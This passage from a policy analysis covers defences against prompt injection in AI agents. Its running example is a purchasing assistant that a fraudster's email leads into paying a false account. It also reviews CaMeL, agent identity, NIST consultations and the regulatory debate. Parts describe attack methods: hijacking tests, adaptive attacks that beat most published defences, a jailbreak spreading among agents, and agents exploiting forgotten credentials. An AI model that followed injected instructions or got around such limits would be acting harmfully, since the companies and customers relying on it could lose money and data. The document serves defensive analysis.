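Someone also has to decide which actions count as high-stakes. Chrome always asks for confirmation before its agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and other consequential actions elsewhere. The list-based check works even if an attacker has manipulated the agent's main model, but the pause may not. A company that can express the threshold as a number or a list has little reason to leave the decision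 to the model.

### The same firms want limits outside the model

None of these three developers proposes relying only on the model and the user. Anthropic told CAISI that "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs" and that the damage from a failure depends mainly on the software and environment around the model. It recommended isolated environments, credentials limited to the task and separate memory for each session.

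OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) likewise combines fixed controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. Google has also published a demonstration agent that handles product returns. Its design assumes an attacker could manipulate the agent, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

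The disagreement with firms that emphasise external limits is therefore mostly about how much to rely on each kind of safeguard. Anthropic says there is no single correct balance, and that a tighter boundary lets an agent work more freely inside it. External limits can also make human approval more effective by reducing the number of requests. If the purchasing assistant could pay only accounts on a list it cannot edit, and only up to the amount of a matching order, the company could let it pay most invoices without asking. The clerk would then have time to phone the few suppliers who say they have changed banks.

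## The case for limits enforced outside the model

Like the employer who caps refunds, the company with the purchasing assistant can expect a fraudster to fool the assistant eventually, and set up its payment system so that the assistant still can't send the money.

Perplexity, whose web browser and other agents have millions of users, argued for this approach in its response to CAISI. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of that response, recommends several layers of defence and argues that at least one must not depend on a language model's reasoning.

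### Why plan for a deceived model

Li and colleagues point out that most computer security assumes a human user. Employees often have enough access to do serious damage. Employers tolerate this because most staff mean well, the threat of punishment deters many of the rest, and everyone works at human speed. The threat of dismissal does not deter a manipulated agent, which could send fifty payments before a clerk noticed the first.

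Filters on incoming text help less than their accuracy figures suggest, because attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 emails a month, ten of them fraudulent, and a filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine emails. Of its roughly 109 alerts, only about one in twelve would be a real attack. The company would have to pay a clerk to check them all or, if it discarded everything flagged, ignore about 100 genuine emails a month. Li and colleagues add that the problem is worse for agents than for chatbots, because agents constantly take in harmless material and the delay from each check adds up over a long task.

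They also doubt that training a model to rank its instructions can give a guarantee, since nothing in the model's design enforces the ranking. Models also tend to give more weight to recent text, and the email will often be the latest thing the assistant has read. Newer models generally do better on tests of how well they follow the ranking, but most of these tests use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to reply in capital letters, so the company can learn little about fraud from a good score.

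The Frontier Model Forum told CAISI that prompt injection is "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models". It recommends combining deterministic controls with defences that use a model's reasoning, rather than relying on external limits alone. It argues that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but that the model and the software built around it bring risks those controls were not designed for.

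One of the Forum's four main concerns is unsafe configuration, such as weak authentication or an agent that a company has extended beyond its intended role. Either can turn a small manipulation into a much larger breach. If the purchasing assistant's login also opens the payroll system, an email about one invoice could expose every employee's salary. Even a company that is very confident in its model has a reason to set limits, because they determine how much it can lose when the model fails.

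### Which limits would stop the false payment

The obvious place to start is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the permissions its job requires. It needs to read the invoices mailbox, look up orders and create payments, but not to open payroll or edit supplier records. Removing those last two permissions would prevent the fraudster from planting new bank details for later invoices, but it would not stop the $18,400 payment, because making payments is the assistant's job. Allowing the assistant to pay suppliers only at the accounts on file would stop it, but many payment systems may not offer a permission that specific. The Forum told CAISI that there are still significant gaps in guidance on how to grant agents access to tools.

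If the payment system can't express such a permission, the company can put a fixed rule in front of it. Deterministic enforcement guarantees that the rule will hold, but the company still has to choose the right one. Li and colleagues give several examples: lists of allowed or forbidden tools, limits on how often an agent can perform a sensitive operation, and checks on the format of the values it passes to a tool. All of these could let the $18,400 payment through, because the payment tool is on the allowed list, a single payment is within any reasonable rate limit, and the fraudster's account number has the right number of digits. To stop the payment, the software must compare the account number in the request with the one on file for that supplier. Comparing names would not work, since the fraudster uses the real supplier's name.

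**Isolation** means running the agent in a closed environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, with limited access to files and networks. It would not stop the false payment either, because the money leaves through a channel the company opened on purpose. It would help, however, if the email caused the assistant to run code that searched the computer for passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, suggests a tightly controlled container for agents on employees' own machines, so they can run commands without reaching everything else on the machine. Isolation matters most for agents that write and run code all day, which may be why Cognition asked for virtual machines.

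Isolation also depends on what shares the closed environment. Li and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to a user's files and messaging apps. Its plugins run in the same process as the central program and inherit its privileges, so a malicious plugin could do whatever the central program can. They also cite a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Training the model could not have prevented this attack, because the attack did not involve the model.

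Monitoring can catch the false payment, but someone must be able to act on the alert before the bank sends the money. For example, software could flag any first payment to a new account, and a clerk could then phone the supplier. Monitoring tools can also miss traffic, as the OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, reported in its answer to CAISI. Some connections between agents and tools begin as ordinary web traffic and then switch to WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way channel open. Security products that inspect only ordinary web traffic can't read what passes after the switch.

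The last resort is to reverse the action. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or put an old account number back in a supplier's record. But it can't recall a bank transfer on its own, and the fraudster will probably have moved the money within hours. A delay works better, because if the payment system held every first payment to a new account for two days, anyone at the company could cancel it in that time. Recovery also has risks. Li and colleagues warn that software resuming an interrupted task may repeat actions it has already taken. If the assistant crashed after sending a payment but before recording it, it might pay the same invoice again after restarting. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the payment system reject duplicates.

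### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Even with all of these limits in place, the model that reads the fraudster's email still decides what to do next. Some researchers have tried to separate the reading from the deciding. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Li and colleagues use it to illustrate the principle that untrusted text should not influence which tools an agent calls or in what order.

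CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a Python-like language. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside material. It has no tools and only extracts the information the plan requires. Ordinary software then runs the plan step by step and tracks where each piece of information came from.

Suppose the manager types "pay this week's invoices". The privileged model writes a plan to open each invoice email, extract the supplier, amount and account number, find the matching order and make the payment. The quarantined model reads the fraudster's email and returns the supplier's name, $18,400 and the new account number. If the fraudster also asked for a copy of the customer database, the system would not send it, because the plan has no step for that and the quarantined model cannot add one.

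The false account number is harder to stop, because the plan calls for an account number. CaMeL's second protection is meant for such cases. The software labels each value with its source and checks the labels against security policies before it runs a tool. A policy that the payment tool accepts account numbers only from the supplier records would block the transfer. If nobody had written that policy, the software would follow the plan and pay the fraudster.

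CaMeL therefore offers a strong guarantee with a narrow scope. Whatever an email contains, it can't change the sequence of steps or cause data to be sent where a policy forbids it. This protection comes from the software that runs the plan, so it holds even if the email fools the quarantined model. But it doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. An email could still falsely claim that a delivery had arrived.

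The guarantee moderately reduces how many tasks an agent can complete, at least in tests. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the test environment that CAISI also used to study hijacking, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about one-twelfth fewer. Tasks are especially difficult for this design when the next step depends on something the agent has yet to read, as in "do whatever the warehouse asks for in its email". Li and colleagues think open-ended work remains unsolved for CaMeL and similar designs, because users make new and complicated requests and nobody can list every legitimate sequence of steps in advance. A purchasing assistant that does the same few jobs every week would probably lose less usefulness than a general office assistant.

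### Giving the agent its own identity

A payment system can't enforce a rule about what the assistant may do if it can't identify which requests come from the assistant. According to the OpenID Foundation, many companies have this problem because employees give agents their own passwords, keys or logged-in sessions. The foundation considers this the most pressing threat to agent security.

Suppose a clerk sets up the purchasing assistant with her own login. The bank's records will show that she sent $18,400 to a fraudster, and investigators won't be able to tell from them whether she or the assistant did it. OpenID's members report that assistants at private equity firms read confidential deal documents under partners' logins, and that agents at insurers decide claims under human adjusters' logins. They don't name the firms, so outsiders can't check these reports, but any log that records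 only the login can't distinguish between two users who share it. Shared logins also weaken the tools that look for stolen accounts, because those tools rely on each login showing one person's habits.

OpenID's main recommendation is to give every agent its own credential, cryptographically linked to both the agent's software and the person or organisation it acts for. The payment system would then receive a request from "the purchasing assistant, acting for this clerk". OpenID would also like the identity to cover the agent's configuration, because agents with the same model but different instructions can behave very differently. Existing identity systems have no standard way to record an agent's configuration.

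The credential shows who is asking, and a separate **token** shows what the agent may do. A token is a digital pass that a service accepts instead of a password. In OpenID's proposal, an agent has no lasting permissions. Each time it needs access, it asks a gateway, which issues a token for one service, one kind of operation and a short period. The assistant might receive a token that works only in the payment system, allows one payment against one order and expires after five minutes. OpenID's members have seen agents with tokens that last four months, and anyone who stole one could have used it repeatedly until it expired. Newer protocols reduce this risk by requiring the agent to prove that it also holds a secret key.

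When agents delegate work to other agents, OpenID wants authority to shrink at each step, so that no agent passes on more than it received. Suppose a scheduling agent may not make payments but can send requests to a purchasing assistant. An attacker who manipulated the scheduling agent could have it request a payment, and the assistant might make the payment under its own authority. Li and colleagues warn about this kind of escalation in their filing. If the assistant had to use the authority that came with the request, the payment system would refuse, because the scheduling agent had no right to pay anyone. OpenID notes that current token formats do not represent such chains of delegation well, and that the final service may see only the last agent.

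The **audit record** should let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain. OpenID's list includes who issued the authority, which agent received it, who started the request, what the token allowed and for how long, how the authority was narrowed as it was passed on, and what the final service decided. After the false payment, this record would show that the clerk did not send the money herself. The company would also need to keep the email and the assistant's other inputs, because the record would not show why the assistant acted on the email.

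**Revocation** is much easier when the agent has its own identity. The company can shut off the assistant at once and leave the clerk's account working. If the assistant had used her password, the company would have to change it and search for every place the assistant might have saved it or left a session open. Short-lived tokens expire by themselves, and a service can check a list of cancelled tokens before it accepts one. OpenID is particularly concerned about agents that have finished their work but still hold valid permissions. Revocation can prevent a second false payment, but the first has usually gone through before the company revokes access.

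Companies also need to recognise agents that belong to other people. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its filing, the Better Identity Coalition told CAISI that online businesses must distinguish between human customers, agents with a customer's permission and malicious bots. Most existing tools try to block automated visitors, including customers' agents. A business that wants to accept these agents needs proof that a particular person authorised each one, and needs to know which sources of proof to trust. OpenID suggests a framework in which trusted organisations publish signed information about the agents and tools they vouch for. It offers its own OpenID Federation standard as one way to do this, so it has a stake in the choice.

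### NIST's consultation on agent identity

NIST ran a separate consultation on these questions through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* from 5 February to 2 April. It was a concept paper, written before the NCCoE had decided whether to start a project or what it should cover. Commenters emailed their responses instead of posting them to a public docket, though anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

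Booth and colleagues asked more technical questions than CAISI did. They asked what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether the identity should be permanent or last for only one task. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how a company could keep a tamper-proof log, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked what could limit the damage after a successful prompt injection, so they treated identity and manipulation as connected subjects.

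The NCCoE wanted to start with existing standards, such as OAuth, which allows a program to act for a user without the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives each running piece of software a cryptographic identity. The paper proposed three uses inside organisations: helping office staff, analysing security data, and developing software. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, on the grounds that a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they use.

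The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The first result was NIST's August blog post, which drew on the comments and on conversations with companies to list the habits that worried people most, including shared credentials, keys that never expire, overly broad access, and excessive reliance on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

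More specific advice followed on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. It was written by three NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST also wants to keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, which is the central idea of deterministic enforcement.

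These principles closely resemble OpenID's filing, but this is weak evidence of OpenID's influence, because the February paper had already listed delegation, logging and links between agents and users as areas of interest before anyone commented. The change in scope is stronger evidence of influence. In February the NCCoE planned to concentrate on companies' own agents, and by October its principles also covered consumers' agents. Biometric Update reports that the comments and discussions directly shaped the principles. According to NIST's August post, consumers are harder to protect because a business has little control over a customer's agent, and customers will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

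NIST accepts that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten principles. The NCCoE plans to demonstrate them in its laboratory and then publish a practice guide with detailed examples. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI. The page also announces a summary of the comments and invites further comments at any time. This makes it easier to contribute but harder for respondents to know when a decision is close.

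### What limits cost and what they miss

The simplest objection to strict limits is that they make agents less useful. Li and colleagues accept that agents often need broad access to files, databases and accounts to do their work. Nobody would pay for an agent that can do almost nothing, however safe it is. Strict limits can also make a company less secure if employees find ways round them. OpenID warns CAISI of this risk, and reports that identity teams often have only days to connect a new agent, so they fall back on old keys that work immediately. A clerk whose assistant keeps failing may give it her own password.

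How much these limits get in the way depends largely on what happens after a rule blocks an action. If the payment system passes unfamiliar accounts to a clerk instead of rejecting them, the assistant can still handle the rest. A company with 200 suppliers might have three that change banks in a month, and three phone calls are worth making to prevent an $18,400 loss. The trade-off is much worse for a research assistant that visits hundreds of new websites a day, because almost every action would be an exception.

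Good rules are also difficult to write. Li and colleagues concede that detailed permissions require complex policies, which people struggle to specify, check and keep up to date. They suggest starting with roles, as many companies do for employees, so that an agent in an "accounts payable" role would receive a standard set of permissions. They would combine this with a limit on total risk. For example, the purchasing assistant might be allowed to send no more than $5,000 a week to accounts that the company first used in the last month, however it divided up the payments. But the risk from a deleted file or a careless email is harder to measure than the risk from a payment. If a language model estimates the risk, an attacker may be able to manipulate the estimate too. Li and colleagues present the combination as a direction for research.

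Some policies are hard to write because the organisation doesn't know what the rule should be. OpenID gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel with twelve members, each allowed to see different documents. If the agent uses only the permissions that all twelve share, it may be of little use, but if it combines all their permissions, it can show one member's confidential files to the other eleven. OpenID told CAISI that existing frameworks cannot express this choice.

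External limits can also leave gaps. NIST warns in its August post that even an agent with strictly limited authority may exploit a weakness in other software, or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. A fixed rule in the payment system is no protection if the assistant can read a file containing an old administrator's password. This is a serious problem for the claim that external limits work regardless of what the model does. They work only for the routes the company has closed, and a capable agent may find others. Isolation and the removal of old credentials therefore matter even for an agent with very few permissions of its own.

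The objection to the identity proposal is more fundamental, because an agent with perfect credentials can still be wrong about whom to pay. In the purchasing example, the assistant would identify itself correctly, request a token for a payment it is allowed to make, pass every identity check, and send $18,400 to the fraudster. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade site, describes a similar scenario from official guidance, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments that look legitimate in the audit log. A commenter on NIST's August post made the same point: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

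OpenID acknowledges that its federation standard does not address prompt injection. According to Biometric Update, NIST holds that preventing an attacker from borrowing an agent's authority takes delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions together. Identity supports the other measures by letting a payment system apply different rules to the assistant and the clerk. But stopping the fraud takes a check on the account number, which the company could add this week without waiting for a new identity standard. It would need the identity system once it had dozens of agents passing work to one another, because nobody could otherwise tell which agent had asked for the money.

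## Voluntary guidance or binding duties

NIST can advise a company to check account numbers before its purchasing assistant pays anyone, but it can't make the company do so. Most of the trade associations that answered CAISI want the government to offer only advice. The Technology Policy Institute names eight that asked for voluntary guidance in proportion to risk. It also lists Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among the respondents who would extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one. It counts the Competitive Enterprise Institute as a supporter of voluntary guidance too, though that think tank never argues for it in its filing. Apart from its antitrust proposal, the think tank mainly asks for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

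The Future of Life Institute disagrees most clearly, because it wants some duties to be mandatory. Other supporters of a larger public role ask for research, testing or incentives, and the trade associations make several of the same requests in their filings.

### Why trade associations prefer guidance

CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and let companies decide how to achieve them. For the purchasing assistant, an outcome might be that no money goes to an account the supplier has not confirmed. The company could achieve this with a fixed list of confirmed accounts or a phone call to the supplier. A rule that prescribed the method might instead require a clerk to approve every payment, even if the company had found a better check.

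CCIA would accept new laws only where someone has shown a gap in the existing ones. It argues that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) August 2025 lawsuit against Air AI. That case was about allegedly deceptive claims about earnings and refunds. It shows that consumer law applies to companies selling AI, but not that it would cover the sale of an insecure agent.

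The association still wants federal agencies to use their buying power to favour secure products, and to support open-source tools for testing agents. It would also welcome a national privacy law in place of differing state requirements, so it does not object to federal legislation as such. It is fairly strict on human oversight, and says people should confirm consequential actions such as financial transfers.

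One of the main reasons for avoiding mandates is that the technology is changing quickly. TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, argues that early rules could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. Anthropic's approval experiment supports this. A rule written in early 2026 might have required people to approve every action, which proved a much weaker check than a classifier.

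This argument is much weaker against duties that do not prescribe a method. A duty to report the theft of $18,400 would not go out of date when a better model appeared. TechNet and CCIA cite aviation as a precedent because US aviation regulators have moved from uniform requirements to rules based on risk and performance. But those rules are binding, so the precedent supports flexible regulation more than voluntary guidance.

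Outcome-based rules also need a reliable way to measure the outcome. TechNet suggests measuring resistance to prompt injection and the time it takes to notice unusual behaviour, while CCIA concedes that methods for evaluating agents are at an early stage. A regulator would have to specify the attacks used in testing as well as the success rate allowed. Under a rule that allowed 20% of attacks to succeed, the agent in CAISI's hijacking tests would have passed against existing attacks but failed badly against those designed for its model.

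The argument from cost is strongest for small companies. ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small and medium-sized developers, says fixed compliance costs are one of their main obstacles. If an audit cost $60,000, it would take 6% of revenue at a firm with $1 million in revenue, but only 0.006% at a firm with $1 billion. Neither ACT nor CCIA estimates what rules for agents would cost. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the Consumer Technology Association put the economic benefit at $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the benefit a particular duty would remove.

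Another advantage of existing frameworks is that security staff know them. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the Information Technology Industry Council expected companies to use another NIST draft, on cybersecurity for AI, to cover AI risks in the security programmes they already run. BSA (2026), a software trade association, likewise wants to modernise traditional defences without replacing them. Staff who already review which employees can make payments could add the purchasing assistant to the same review. A separate regime might give them a second set of terms and forms for much the same work.

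The Future of Life Institute agrees that least privilege and other established principles apply to agents. It thinks the existing frameworks need extensions because they assume predictable software, do not settle whose instructions should prevail when a user, a developer and a platform disagree, and do not cover harm that arises from many agents interacting. Both sides want NIST to write the extensions but disagree about what they should contain.

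### What supporters of a larger public role ask for

The Future of Life Institute and two groups of researchers set out a larger role for government, but only the institute asks for new mandatory duties. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that takes no institutional position. Greenstadt and colleagues wrote for the Computing Research Association.

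| Respondent | What companies would do | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Report incidents above a set scale and disclose an agent's components, both as duties | Clarify liability under existing law; set minimum security standards for federal purchases |
| Hayum and colleagues | Keep records of agents' activity for perhaps 30 days, under voluntary guidelines | Research and stress-test groups of agents; help to develop open identity standards and a shared list of warning signs |
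| Greenstadt and colleagues | Follow guidance on coding agents, with no duty to do so | Write that guidance; create incentives for secure design; support research on defences |

The Future of Life Institute wants mandatory incident reports because companies have reasons to hide their failures and none of them can see the pattern across companies. If a fraudster sent the same email to a thousand companies, each victim would know only about its own loss. A central team that received their reports could recognise that the emails were part of one campaign and warn everyone else. The institute suggests placing this team in the cybersecurity agency CISA or running it with an industry body. It would limit the duty to report to companies above a certain level of capability or deployment, but does not say where to set the threshold.

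Its other proposed duty is an AI bill of materials, which lists the model, software, tools and outside services in an agent, with their versions and known vulnerabilities. If researchers found a flaw in a component that reads invoices, the company could check whether its assistant used that component. CCIA warns that compulsory public disclosures could give attackers a guide to a model's weaknesses. This risk is a good reason to restrict who sees a list of unfixed flaws, but a weak argument against confidential reports to an agency.

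NIST could not impose either duty itself, so Congress or a regulator with suitable powers would have to act. Much of the rest of the institute's programme would not require new legislation. The institute considers clear liability the most effective way to make companies adopt security practices, and wants officials to confirm that existing negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud laws cover harm caused by agents. It wants the Treasury to confirm that payments by agents require the same compliance checks as payments by people. It also wants model providers to commit to registering customers who run autonomous agents, which would affect many more companies than a reporting duty for the largest.

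The institute and TechNet both start from the speed of change but reach opposite conclusions. TechNet wants room for experiments because nobody yet knows the best safeguards. The institute argues, in effect, that guidance written for today's agents will be out of date by the time companies adopt it, so an advanced agent should be treated as untrusted until someone verifies it. TechNet's approach is better for choosing between two kinds of filter, where a wrong choice is easy to change, but the institute has the better argument about actions that nobody can undo.

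Hayum and colleagues focus on risks that one company can't study alone. They cite an experiment in which a jailbreak planted in one agent's memory spread through a simulated network of a million agents after 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. They admit that real deployments are less uniform. Even so, a company that tests its own agent thoroughly learns little about how it will behave among thousands of agents from other firms. Public testing would therefore be useful even if every company behaved responsibly.

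The record-keeping proposal from Hayum and colleagues is harder to achieve through voluntary guidelines. Investigators need records of what an agent did, but AI providers attract business customers by promising to store nothing. A provider that followed the guidelines when its rivals did not could lose those customers. The researchers recognise that incentives discourage providers from keeping records, and would limit the records to technical data about agents' behaviour, with controls on access. They do not ask for a binding duty to keep records, although imposing one on every provider would remove the competitive disadvantage. Their main legislative suggestion is that any replacement for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may need to cover this data explicitly.

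Greenstadt and colleagues accept that NIST can't compel anyone, but think it can establish widely used expectations. They want it to turn "human in the loop" into testable practices. For coding agents, this would mean naming the people accountable for the code, setting points at which a person must review it, and defining how to tell whether that oversight is adequate. They also say developers routinely put security far behind new capabilities, and they ask NIST to explore incentives to change this but don't propose any.

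They are also wary of excessive control. Their example is a university system that was considering "AI Risk Officers" who would have to approve AI research in advance. They ask who would have the expertise for the job, and whether researchers could continue without approval. They also warn that a lack of regulation could let industry exploit the public with opaque systems. They therefore want research and commercial products treated differently, which a single rule for all agents might not allow.

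### Whether companies follow voluntary advice

Voluntary guidance protects people only if companies act on it. Least privilege has been in NIST's catalogue of security controls for about two decades, yet TechNet reports that practitioners still find agents with exposed keys, weak authentication and more access than they need. TechNet opposes rigid mandates, so it had little reason to exaggerate these failures. The Future of Life Institute also says that permission limits and activity logs are well understood but rarely implemented properly in agents, and OpenID's members described a similar problem.

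These filings do not establish how common the failures are. They show that general advice has not been enough, but they predate the first official US guidance written specifically for agents, so they are not evidence that more specific advice would fail.

Respondents explain the failures differently. ACT says small developers are willing to manage risk but face uncertainty, fragmented guidance and high fixed costs. It wants practical templates and a basic set of measures that most developers can afford. The Future of Life Institute thinks companies will act when failure puts them at legal risk. Each is probably right about some companies. A template is much more useful to a developer who doesn't know how to limit an agent's permissions than to one who knows how but prefers to save the money.

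The case for a binding duty is also stronger where an agent's failures mostly hurt people outside the company using it. The company with the purchasing assistant would lose its own $18,400, so it already has a strong reason to follow good advice. If a company's manipulated agent exposed the bank details of 50,000 customers, those customers would suffer much of the harm, and the company would have less reason to prevent it.

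### How advice becomes an obligation

The Technology Policy Institute doubts that calling a NIST standard voluntary makes much practical difference. It expects courts, government buyers and insurers to make companies follow the standard once it is published.

In a negligence suit, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. If a company sued the firm that sold it an AI purchasing assistant, its lawyers could ask why the seller had not followed NIST's advice on limiting payments. The seller would need a good answer, even though no law required it to follow the advice. A federal agency could also write the advice into its contracts, and an insurer could refuse cover or charge more if a customer ignored it.

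The Institute gives no examples, but US defence contracting shows how procurement can make guidance binding. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets out security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. NIST cannot enforce them, but the Pentagon has made compliance a condition of many contracts since the end of 2017. For years contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Pentagon then developed a certification programme to check their claims, and began adding it to contracts in November 2025.

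This only partly matches the process the Technology Policy Institute describes, since NIST wrote the publication for agencies to use in contracts. A general guide for companies might never become a contract term. Still, the case shows that NIST's text can become binding even without regulatory powers, and suggests that an obligation may not be enough without checks. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument about agents, and wants people with no commercial interest in a system to assess its risks.

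ACT cites a February 2026 Reuters report that the certification programme is expensive for small suppliers, that there are too few auditors, and that some small firms are thinking of leaving the defence industry. The report supports ACT's concern about fixed costs, but it can't establish whether the money is well spent because it does not show whether certified suppliers suffer fewer breaches.

Independent checks do not require a legal duty. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, recommends combining voluntary frameworks with independent review. It has developed certification protocols for AI hiring tools and presumably wants more of this work. Such a scheme could let careful companies prove their claims, but the least careful companies would be the least likely to join.

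Companies do not have to follow NIST's generative AI profile, but a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives them a legal reason to do so. A company has a defence under the law if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the profile or another recognised framework.

CCIA's filing also suggests that there are limits to how voluntary such guidance is. It gives NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as an example of a voluntary baseline, then cites a 2016 FTC article on how the framework fits with the commission's data security enforcement. This may affect banks most, because they already have supervisors. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the two banking associations want guidance to be voluntary and technology-neutral. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also told NIST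 that such guidance would help banks comply with their legal obligations. They seem to expect it to count as evidence of good practice.

If guidance often becomes binding in these ways, companies that prefer it to regulation give up a procedural protection. An agency issuing a binding rule must give reasoned answers to public comments, but NIST can publish guidance without them. If a court or government buyer later relies on that guidance, a small developer might have to meet a requirement even though no official had to answer its objections.

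### Who gains from a standard

A standard can also change which companies succeed. The Technology Policy Institute's main example is agent identity, where a firm could gain a lasting advantage if NIST adopted its design. A certification scheme or a required type of enforcement software could have the same effect.

Even so, the Institute does not think regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own benefit, is a serious danger now. The filings came from many parts of the market, including model developers, cloud platforms, identity companies and makers of monitoring tools. The Institute argues that no part is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to determine the whole framework.

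This argument is only moderately reassuring. A firm can profit from one part of the framework without controlling the whole, as the identity example shows. The parts are also less separate than the argument implies, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell models, cloud hosting and identity services. Open standards, the starting point for NIST's identity project, reduce the danger more directly because any firm can build to them.

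TechNet raised concerns about competition, although the Technology Policy Institute says ACT was the only respondent to do so directly. TechNet warns against "pay to play" identity schemes, in which developers would need costly certificates or a particular platform's tokens before other services trusted their agents. It expects such schemes to reduce competition and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. It also wants protection against services that block unidentified agents by default or charge them for access. These warnings are notable because TechNet's members include large technology companies, though such companies would also dislike paying a rival's fees.

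ACT worries more about guidance written with the largest companies in mind, and suggests judging an agent by its authority, including what actions it can take, what data it can reach and how much oversight it receives. This would spare a small developer whose agent only drafts marketing copy, but not a five-person company whose agent makes payments, because the money at risk does not depend on the developer's size. ACT's templates could lower that company's costs, but risk-based guidance will still sometimes be demanding for small firms.

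### What evidence would settle the dispute

The dispute over whether companies would adopt voluntary guidance is the easiest to settle. Independent auditors could sample companies that use agents and check whether each agent has its own credential, only the access it needs, tokens that expire quickly and a log it cannot alter, then repeat the audit a year after NIST publishes detailed guidance. If most companies had improved, including those without a regulator or a government contract, the trade associations would have a strong case for voluntary guidance. If only banks and government contractors had improved, binding duties would look more necessary. A comparison with Singapore would not isolate the effect of a binding duty, because Singapore's guidance is also voluntary.

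The audits should also record what each company spent and how many people it employs. If small firms paid far more in proportion to their revenue, or stopped offering agents, ACT's concern would deserve a response such as simpler requirements or public funding for audits. The fees that identity providers charge, and how easily a developer can switch between them, would be the useful evidence on competition. Court judgments, contract terms and insurers' application forms would show how often NIST's advice had become an obligation.

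It is much harder to find out whether following the advice reduces harm. Researchers would have to compare incidents at companies that follow it with incidents at similar companies that don't. If reporting is voluntary, a careful company may appear to have more incidents because it looks for and reports them. TechNet would like developers to share anonymous data on how people use agents, which would help, but the companies with the most to hide could decline.

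A limited reporting duty could provide the missing evidence before anyone decided on a general one. For example, the government could require companies that sell it AI agents to file confidential incident reports for two years, then compare those reports with what the same companies disclosed voluntarily. A large difference would support the Future of Life Institute's claim that voluntary reporting leaves out too much. A small difference would support the trade associations, as would finding that a five-person firm needed weeks to prepare its reports.

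## How well the proposed defences withstand attack

The company with the purchasing assistant could relax most of the limits it sets outside the model if the model were almost impossible to fool. Researchers have tested many models and defences and found attack success rates from zero to 100%. Much of that spread comes from how hard the testers tried, which attacks they used and what they counted as a success.

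### Old attacks make a defence look strong

In the January 2025 hijacking tests that CAISI cited in its request, new attacks designed for one model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI's staff developed the attacks on some tasks in a simulated office and tested them on others, so the attacks were not simply fitted to the test. They also worked in simulated travel, chat and banking settings, which suggests that a fraudster may not need to know much about a company's systems.

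Averages from such tests can mislead. The success rate averaged 57% across five attacker goals. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but they rarely got it to complete a long sequence of steps ending in stolen files and a ransom demand. A company deciding what to permit needs the figure for each goal, because an attack that rarely succeeds can do far more harm than one that often does.

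Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes an attack, observes how the defended model responds, and uses the result to propose a better one. More than 500 people also tried to find attacks by hand in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

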